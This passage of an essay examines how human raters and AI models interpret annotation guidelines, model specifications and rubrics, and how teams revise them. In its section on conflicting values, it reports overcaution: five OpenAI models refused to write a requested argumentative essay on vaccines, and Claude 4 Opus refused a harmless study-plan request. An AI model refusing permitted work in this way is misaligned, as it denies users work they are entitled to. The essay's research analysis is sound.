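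These swaps are a strange test, though, because a human rater who found "riot" defined as a drone strike might well assume it was a printing error and keep using the ordinary meaning. He, Brandt and colleagues, whose models also did badly after a swap, note that they didn't give human coders the same test.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, created more natural conflicts by asking nine models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to label toxic messages, sometimes with a definition borrowed from another dataset. The definitions did have an effect, since narrow ones made the models flag too few messages and broad ones too many. But definitions, examples and other prompting corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given only the task's name, and only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Average confidence stayed between 85% and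 91% whichever definition the models received, so a developer can't use it to detect a wrong definition.

Some of those errors may not have been misreadings. A borrowed definition of hate speech produced slightly more accurate labels (82.6%) than the datasets' own definitions (82.0%), which suggests that the datasets' creators hadn't always followed their own text. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that reference labels can depend on conventions that nobody could recover from the written rules, in which case a model loses marks for following those rules.

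The best evidence on recent models comes from Mamaev and colleagues. They gave Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same texts with rival published definitions of six concepts. They compared the effect of switching definitions with the effect of rewording a definition without changing its requirements. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Concept | Labels changed by a rival definition | Labels changed by rewording |
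|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

A rival definition always changed more labels than rewording did. In one case, about a dozen people had protested outside a high school. All three models counted this as a protest when the definition required at least three participants and rejected it when the definition required at least 50, and each cited the minimum as its reason. The models found hate speech in at most 3.3% of the texts under any definition, so the low figures for hate speech don't show that they ignored the definitions.

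A model can respond to a definition without applying it correctly. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that one required the victim to die. Every text that met the stricter definition should have met the looser one, but between 4.5% and 9.6% of them did not receive the same label under both. Some of the effect of rewording may also be noise. When the researchers repeated some of Sonnet's assassination labels with an identical prompt, 12.2% changed, about as many as when they reworded the definition.

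### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts

Zhang and colleagues tested what models do when the values in a specification conflict. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. They also produced versions in which the user already favored one of the values. This gave them more than 300,000 varied scenarios. In one, a user who meets the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model can do as the user asks or protect the business from a bad decision.

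Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used it to score every answer on both values. Their measure of disagreement was

D = max(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. If half the models scored 6 on one value and half scored 2, D would be at least 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high. More than 70,000 scenarios divided most of the models. Where they differed, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

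Models from different companies have different specifications, so their disagreements can't reveal a fault in any one specification. The researchers therefore checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the entire Spec and marked each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most judges marked it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% figure would have been 49.4%.

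The researchers read some of these cases and found contradictions in the Spec. It tells models to "assume best intentions" but also restricts dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or from somebody planning harm, answering may break the restriction, but refusing may mean failing to assume best intentions. They also found the phrase "objective point of view" ambiguous. One model stressed fairness when asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, while another stressed market conditions. The judges failed both for lack of objectivity, though it's hard to say what a neutral answer would have been.

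The Spec also did not cover some differences in quality. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others did not, but the judges passed all five.

### Whether disagreement shows that the text is faulty

Zhang and colleagues argue that if a specification is clear and five models answer in different ways, at least one of them should comply. When all five fail, the text may have made compliance impossible. But the models may also have learned a clear text badly. Their results for three samples of 1,000 scenarios help to compare these explanations:

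| Scenarios | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Failures of every kind were more common where the models disagreed. Among random scenarios in which at least one model failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time (1.1 / 23.9). Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, the figure was 6.2% (5.1 / 82.1), but the samples are too small to show whether the two rates differ. Most of the rise in unanimous failure therefore came with a general rise in failure, which difficult requests could cause even if the text were perfectly clear.

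Some disagreements between models had causes other than the wording of the guidelines. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology that Claude 4 Sonnet answered. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a separate safety filter on Opus. OpenAI's five models also varied in size and age, so some had probably learned the same policy better than others.

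Models can also agree with one another while departing from the text. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges failed them because the Spec says "no topic is off limits" and includes an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Zhang and colleagues see a tension in the Spec between factual accuracy and presenting every perspective. But since the models agreed and the Spec contained a similar example, training that made them overcautious explains the refusals at least as well.

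The judges' own disagreements are better evidence about the text, because the judges were given it and didn't have to rely on what they had learned about it in training. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of 5,000 answers, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. OpenAI's human raters agreed at a similar rate on InstructGPT, although they were comparing outputs rather than checking compliance.

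One user wanted a science curriculum for home-schooled children that avoided evolution and climate change, and a model supplied it. Under the Spec's accuracy provisions, o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for omitting well-established science. Both judges understood the answer, but the Spec was unclear about whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate. No judge was consistently the strictest, and when the researchers checked the judges' disagreements, they found that most were differences of interpretation like this one.

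Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to find passages worth checking, but someone has to read the passage to show that the wording is at fault. A reader can confirm the contradiction over good intentions, for example, from the text alone.

### Rubrics that leave the score open

Short rubrics can cause the same trouble as a long specification. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) asked models to predict how the writers of 14 historical autobiographies had behaved in passages withheld from the models. AI judges scored the predictions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant "Wrong prediction" and 1 meant "Refuses or off-base". Under this rubric, a model that honestly said it had too little evidence would score lower than one that guessed wrongly.

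The judges didn't always apply this rule, and sometimes gave honest refusals a 2 or a 3, especially when the refusal included related facts. They may have been interpreting the rubric by its purpose, or just rewarding answers that looked informed. The five main judges ranked answers in much the same order, with pairwise correlations between 0.86 and 0.93, but agreed less on the scores themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.659. This disagreement matters little when a developer only wants to know which of two models is better, but a good deal when the scores are used as a training reward.

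Other rubrics have clear criteria but don't explain how to combine them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of two travel plans, one that keeps to the budget and one that exceeds it but has better food and a more relaxed pace. The first plan wins only if the budget counts for more than the other two criteria together, and a rubric without weights doesn't specify whether it does. In the study's tests, 577 verdicts had no support in the rubric but stayed the same when the order of the options changed. All 577 favoured the option that met more criteria, a shortcut that wasn't allowed in the test. A person might choose the same option, so agreement with a human label wouldn't show that the judge had used a rule that wasn't in the rubric.

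### People and models with the same guideline

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* compares people and models on seven tasks with detailed guidelines. On average, human labels counted as correct 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a single model and 74.7% for the best team of cooperating models. The single model was 2 points behind people at judging whether a text raised privacy concerns about disease, but 67 points behind at picking out medical terms.

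This comparison favours people in two ways. A human label counted as correct if at least one of four colleagues gave the same label, while a model's label had to match at least two of the five people. If each person has a 50% chance of choosing a certain label, that label counts as correct 94% of the time when a human gives it and 81% when a model does. The human raters had also tried out each guideline first, and its writers had revised it to answer their questions. The text therefore addressed the points that had confused people, but not necessarily those that would confuse a model.

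In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three AI judges graded essays from the Thai bar exam. On one answer, all six noticed the same missing citation but disagreed about which grade the regulations gave it. One examiner was strict and the other two generous, while the AI judges all chose a grade in between. The same split appeared on all three contested answers to that question. The regulations permitted both human readings, so the AI judges' unanimity doesn't show that theirs was the right one. A developer who saw only the AI judges' grades would have had no sign that the regulations were unclear.

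### Clear text or shared bias

AI judges sometimes agree because the text is clear. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three judges withheld the top score from an answer, and all identified its false claim that an SD card needs no power supply. The reference label was the top score, contrary to the rubric's wording, so the judges' agreement is a reason to doubt the label in this case.

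In other cases, judges agree because of something they share. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether rubrics can be improved cheaply by clarifying the clauses that AI judges dispute, without collecting new human labels. The study used five judges from three companies and three sets of human labels. The clarifications made the judges agree more with one another but no more with people. Judges from different companies can still share a bias, perhaps because their models learned from much of the same text.

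A developer can test for this by changing the text. Suppose five AI judges all pass the reply "Call an ambulance now" under the instruction to mark down medical advice. The developer could define medical advice to include telling someone what to do about a symptom, then run the judges again. If they still pass the reply, they are probably relying on their own idea of medical advice. If they now mark it down, they can follow a definition, and their earlier agreement came from how they interpreted the undefined phrase. The developer should also repeat the original prompt and try a reworded one, as Mamaev and colleagues did, to see how many labels change even though the instruction's meaning hasn't. The guideline's writers still have to decide whether the ambulance reply should pass, since these checks can't show that.

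## Revision, precedent and appeal

Suppose a guideline tells raters to mark down medical advice, but its writers decide that "Call an ambulance now" should pass. They have to amend the text, make sure every rater knows about the change, and deal with the labels raters gave under the old wording.

### The working cycle

Most teams revise in cycles. Several raters label the same small pilot sample, the team examines their disagreements, and someone amends the guideline before the raters label more. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a similar routine for raters who join later. They label a few documents that have gold labels, and if agreement is too low, the team retrains them or, preferably, refines the guideline. Refining makes sense because retraining helps only the people who attend it. A language model can propose the new wording, though it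 may raise agreement by making a rule less demanding.

The right remedy depends on what caused the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes. The remedies in the table are theirs, and the examples are invented:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater overlooks a dosage in the last line of a reply | Retrain raters, give them feedback or remove them |
| Ambiguity | The guideline doesn't settle whether "call an ambulance" is medical advice | Improve the instructions or the categories |
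| Impossibility | The reply discusses a photograph that the rater can't see | Prepare the data again or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Raters differ on whether a blunt remark about weight is hurtful | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity | The developer wants patients' opinions but hired students | Change who does the labelling |

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* describes one such cycle. For each of seven tasks, ten professional annotators labelled about 50 pilot items. The researchers collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guideline. Five of the ten then labelled each of 1,500 items without seeing one another's labels. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, still ranged from 0.39 to 0.84. It was above 0.8 for three tasks with 22 to 31 categories, including sorting bills and picking out medical terms, but only 0.45 for sorting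 social texts into 15 categories and 0.39 for a yes-or-no question about disease and privacy.

The researchers revised the guidelines so that any remaining disagreement would come from difficult items and not from different readings of the rules. Kappa alone can't confirm that this worked. A pilot of 50 items is also too small to reliably expose rare problems. A problem that affects 1% of items has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of appearing in a random sample of 50, yet it would affect about 15 of the 1,500 items. A problem that affects 5% of items has a 92% chance of appearing. Teams can improve these odds by adding items they expect to be awkward.

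*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes guideline revisions that continued long after labelling began. The researchers relabelled part of ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. They assumed that earlier research on its faults would let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but questions in the group chat kept exposing new cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They also asked annotators at first to label every visible object. Labels for objects only a few dozen pixels wide depended on how hard each person looked, so the researchers limited the task to objects that stand out at first viewing.

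Adding a clause for every new case eventually makes a guideline worse. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, a 2016 study of how crowdworkers judge search results, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tried to clarify each corner case. Their instructions became unwieldy, and every batch of work still produced new corner cases. The team then switched to very short instructions and a scale with self-explanatory labels. This suits a familiar idea like relevance, but it would not help a rater decide whether the ambulance reply gives medical advice.

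The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed faced similar trade-offs. One struggled to make guidelines comprehensive without making them too long. Another observed that people's understanding of a concept changes as they label, so early and late labels may differ even if the guidelines stay the same. A researcher whose team was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts gave the most detailed account of a change. Speakers interrupted one another so often that raters couldn't tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. To raise agreement, the team had raters judge longer stretches of text. A claim that a woman had wanted sex then counted once even if a lawyer repeated it, although the researcher thought repetition would influence listeners.

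### Labels from before the change

Amending a rule doesn't change existing labels. Suppose raters compared a refusal with "Call an ambulance now" 600 times under the old text and always chose the refusal, then 300 times under the amended text and always chose the ambulance reply. A reward model trained on all 900 labels will predict that the refusal wins two-thirds of the time. To make the model favor the ambulance reply, the team must relabel more than 150 of the old comparisons or delete more than 300 of them.

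A team can find the labels affected by a guideline change only if it knows which version each rater was using. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical-trial reports, has numbered guideline versions. Its annotators refined the first version on 132 abstracts and later revised 500 abstracts to match the second. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset on prion diseases, lists what changed. Annotators at first did not label "brain" as an anatomical location or "death" as a complication, but the final guideline requires both. The PrionNER team merged several rounds of training labels into one corpus without keeping each annotator's labels separate, so it could not formally compare the two annotators' labels. Volkov and colleagues are taking the most thorough approach by having annotators revisit finished images under the final guidelines.

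### How rulings become precedent

In common-law countries, a higher court's decision binds lower courts in later cases with similar facts. A judge who finds an important difference in the facts can "distinguish" the earlier case and decline to follow it. Labelling projects develop a rough equivalent when a supervisor's answer in a chat channel or a gold label settles one case and raters apply it to others. Outsiders who obtain the guideline usually won't see these rulings, so they may misjudge what raters were told to do.

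Suppose a supervisor rules that "Call an ambulance now" is not medical advice, and a rater then meets a reply that tells a user to hold a burn under cool running water. The burn reply may pass if the ruling exempts emergencies, but it fails if the ruling exempts referrals to professionals. The rater can't tell which exemption applies without knowing the supervisor's reason. Gold labels without explanations create the same problem.

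Rulings can also conflict when two supervisors answer the same question differently in separate channels, and a labelling project may have no rule about whose answer prevails. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that inconsistencies often arise when clients, quality-control staff and annotators hand work to one another without proper documentation. A shared register of rulings would prevent much of this if each entry had a date, a reason and a note of any earlier ruling it replaced.

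### Precedents compared with written rules

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past decisions guide people better than written rules do. Thirty-five members of three Reddit forums decided whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, in two groups defined by their experience of toxic content online, rated how toxic posts were. In one condition, participants consulted the forum's rules or a guideline on toxicity. In the other, software found 15 past cases with similar text, and participants marked each as a precedent or as inapplicable. The software then worked out a decision from the precedents they chose.

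Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched the forum's or group's recorded judgement. Precedents raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups. When a language model chose the precedents, accuracy in the same four groups was 21 to 33 points higher than when it applied the rules.

Participants in the precedent condition also gave their own final decisions, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had picked. In those four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with written rules. The gain appeared only when the chosen precedents determined the result, so showing people relevant examples was not enough. In the remaining group, a forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made with written rules, and binding precedents made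 no significant difference.

The past cases came from the same records as the correct answers, so they showed how each group actually decides. This is an advantage of precedent, because a group's written rules may never have described how it decides. But the method assumes that past decisions were right, so it would repeat any mistakes in them. Cases with similar text can also need different answers. A question about the daily paracetamol limit for an adult differs by a word or two from the same question about a toddler, so somebody still has to distinguish them.

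Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose deliberately building a collection of precedents for chatbots. They gathered 33 legal questions, many from Reddit, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts to learn which facts would change the appropriate kind of reply. When a mobile-game company asked for a legal strategy, the relevant facts included whether children played its games and whether its advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote variants of a question that differed in one such fact. Under the proposal, members of the public rate five kinds of reply to each question, from a refusal to a specific answer that cites laws. The variants should make cases easier to distinguish by showing which differences matter. Feng and colleagues describe the process with examples but don't test its effect on a model.

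*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the main benefit of this approach as the use of detailed examples, which should in theory give a model more specific guidance. Its author now collaborates with researchers developing the approach, who also argue that people can agree on particular cases even where they would struggle to agree on principles. For example, two people might both want a chatbot to ask the game company about children, one out of caution and the other to make the answer more useful. But their agreement may not hold in a case where caution and usefulness favour different replies.

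### Reasons and adjudication

Written reasons show how far a ruling extends, and they may also make raters more careful. McDonnell and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgements of whether a web page was relevant to a search, and asked some workers to paste in two or three supporting sentences from the page. These workers judged more accurately even when the researchers ignored the sentences. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks needed 29 seconds per task with this requirement and 27 without it. Having a second person check the first one's answer and excerpt improved quality further at the same cost.

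A rater can justify calling a page relevant by quoting an excerpt from it, but a rater who marks down the ambulance reply gives a more useful reason by naming the provision they applied and explaining how they understood it. Chen and Zhang's later system collected part of this information with little effort, since participants ticked the rules they had applied or the precedents they had followed. A developer could use these ticks to find the provisions behind most disputes, but would have to ask raters how they had interpreted those provisions.

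Many teams let a senior rater or a researcher settle disputed labels. *Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough review. Two raters sorted 1,000 Arabic posts containing a word for anxiety into six categories, and agreed on only 511. The instructions overlapped, because the rules for the leftover category mentioned news reports, while another category covered worry about public events. One researcher then reviewed every post and proposed a label, and a second checked each proposal. They changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the raters had agreed, all of which a review of disagreements alone would have missed. Of these, 57 were posts that both raters had put in the leftover category and the researchers moved to the one for public events.

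Another rater later labelled 200 of the posts from the written guidelines, matching 75.5% of the labels recorded as verified consensus but only 43.6% of those recorded as adjudicated. Adjudicated posts are probably harder, which would explain some of the gap. But the reviewers had not revised the guidelines or recorded reasons for their decisions on the 489 posts where the original raters disagreed, so the new rater had little chance to learn from those decisions. When adjudicators settle a case without amending the guidelines, later raters face the same problem.

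### Contesting a gold label

Raters also need reasons from the developer, especially when they can lose work over a gold label. McDonnell and colleagues describe how CrowdFlower, a labelling platform, encouraged clients to give a reason for each gold answer and let workers appeal. In their own pilot, the crowdworkers and one of the researchers mostly agreed with each other but not with the official answers, and the researcher could not work out why. Without reasons or appeals, a client who used those answers to screen workers could have rejected sensible people and never learned that the answers were odd.

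*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) argues that instructions help clients impose their own view of the world on the data, and that platforms without a channel for workers' feedback contribute to this. A rater who can't challenge the answer key has to learn to predict it. For an appeal to be worth making, someone other than the key's author should decide it, and a successful appeal should restore the score of everyone who failed that item. Developers can also look for faulty gold labels by checking which items their best raters get wrong.

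Lawyers make similar demands of rules. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, including keeping the rules secret, making them unintelligible and applying them to past conduct. A confidential guideline fails the demand for publicity for users, who can't read the text that shaped the replies they receive. Raters can read the guideline, but not a hidden answer key or a ruling in a channel they never joined.

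The developer has a good reason to hide a test's answer key while the test is in use, because raters could memorize published answers. It can release old items, with explanations, once it stops using them. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to hide the guideline, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish long specifications for their models.

Keeping a guideline confidential does not in itself make it unclear or retroactive, though outsiders can't check whether it is clear. Fuller's worry about retroactive rules would apply to withholding pay for work that followed the rule in force at the time, but not to relabelling old data under a new rule, because relabelling punishes nobody.

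### The case for keeping disagreement

Teams that revise a guideline until raters agree assume that each item should end up with one label. Researchers who favour perspectivism reject this assumption for many tasks. They argue that some disagreement is information about the people who will read the text, and that these revisions destroy it.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, argues that a single correct label may not exist because language often has several valid interpretations. A majority can also outvote the people who know most. In one study the survey cites, members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Many differences between annotators are stable enough to predict, unlike random mistakes. For instance, people's moral values influence what they find offensive more strongly than where they live does.

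On this view, better instructions are the wrong remedy for subjectivity, although Harvey and colleagues recommend them. If a guideline defines remarks about weight as hurtful only when they contain an insult, raters may well agree, but the developer will learn only how well they apply its definition, not whom the remarks hurt. The high agreement then hides that anyone objected, and a model trained on the dataset may treat the developer's taste as a fact about harm.

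Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one alternative. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, a model learns to predict each person's vote from the text, the individual and their demographic group. The developer then chooses who sits on a simulated jury. Suppose the model predicts that a joke would offend 80% of the people it mocks and 20% of everyone else. A jury of 12 with two members from the mocked group would cast 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 votes against the joke on average, so it would probably pass. With nine such members, the average would be 7.8 votes and the joke would probably fail. A majority vote among raters also depends on who is in the group, which is usually determined by who happened to be hired. Jury learning requires the developer to choose the group's composition openly, and the developer can be asked to defend that choice.

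The developer must still decide who should sit on the jury, which is the hardest question. The method's predictions may also be poor. Xu and Jurgens note that demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, that adding them to a model sometimes helps little, and that a group's average is an unreliable guide to any one member. Some disagreement is also noise. In a study they cite of four language tasks, people contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time.

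Whether to resolve or preserve disagreement between raters depends on whether the labelling is prescriptive or descriptive, in Röttger and colleagues' terms. For a company applying its own policy, disagreement is useful mainly as a sign that the guidelines are unclear, while a company studying people's opinions needs to preserve it. One project can do both by revising its definition of a joke about religion until all raters apply it the same way, while still recording each rater's view of whether the joke is offensive.

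### Telling a defective sentence from a difference in values

Before changing a disputed sentence in the guidelines, a team should find out how much of the disagreement is noise by having raters label the same items twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. If two raters hold the same view and make occasional slips independently and equally often, each will agree with the other as often as with their own earlier labels. Raters who repeat their own labels 75% of the time and match each other 75% of the time therefore show no sign of a consistent difference. If they repeat their own labels 90% of the time but match each other only 70% of the time, they probably do differ, either in how they read the text or in what they value.

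The team should also check whether the item lacks context. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured each rater's uncertainty separately from disagreement between raters, using ratings of comment toxicity and word similarity. Adding context reduced individual uncertainty by 21% to 26% for the most ambiguous tenth of items. Guidelines produced by group discussion reduced disagreement by 11% to 22% for the most disputed tenth. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, perhaps because raters who understood an item better could see more clearly that they disagreed. In a simulation, choosing the remedy item by item reduced both problems among the most uncertain items, but the overall improvement was not significant when items that needed no remedy were included.

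Neither check distinguishes a misread sentence from a difference in values. A team could do that by asking raters, for each item, which label the guideline requires and which they would choose without it.

| What the guideline requires | What raters would choose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | Raters agree | No problem with this item |
| Raters agree | Raters differ | The sentence is clear and raters' values differ |
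| Raters differ | Raters agree | The sentence is defective |
| Raters differ | Raters differ | The sentence is defective, and raters may be filling the gap with their own values |

Different people should answer each question, because Struchiner and colleagues found that people judged violations differently when they were also asked about blame. If both sets of answers are split, the team can amend the sentence and ask a new group the first question. If the new group agrees on what the guideline requires, the old wording caused the first split. The team should still keep the answers to the second question, because the raters' own views have not changed and the amended sentence will hide them.
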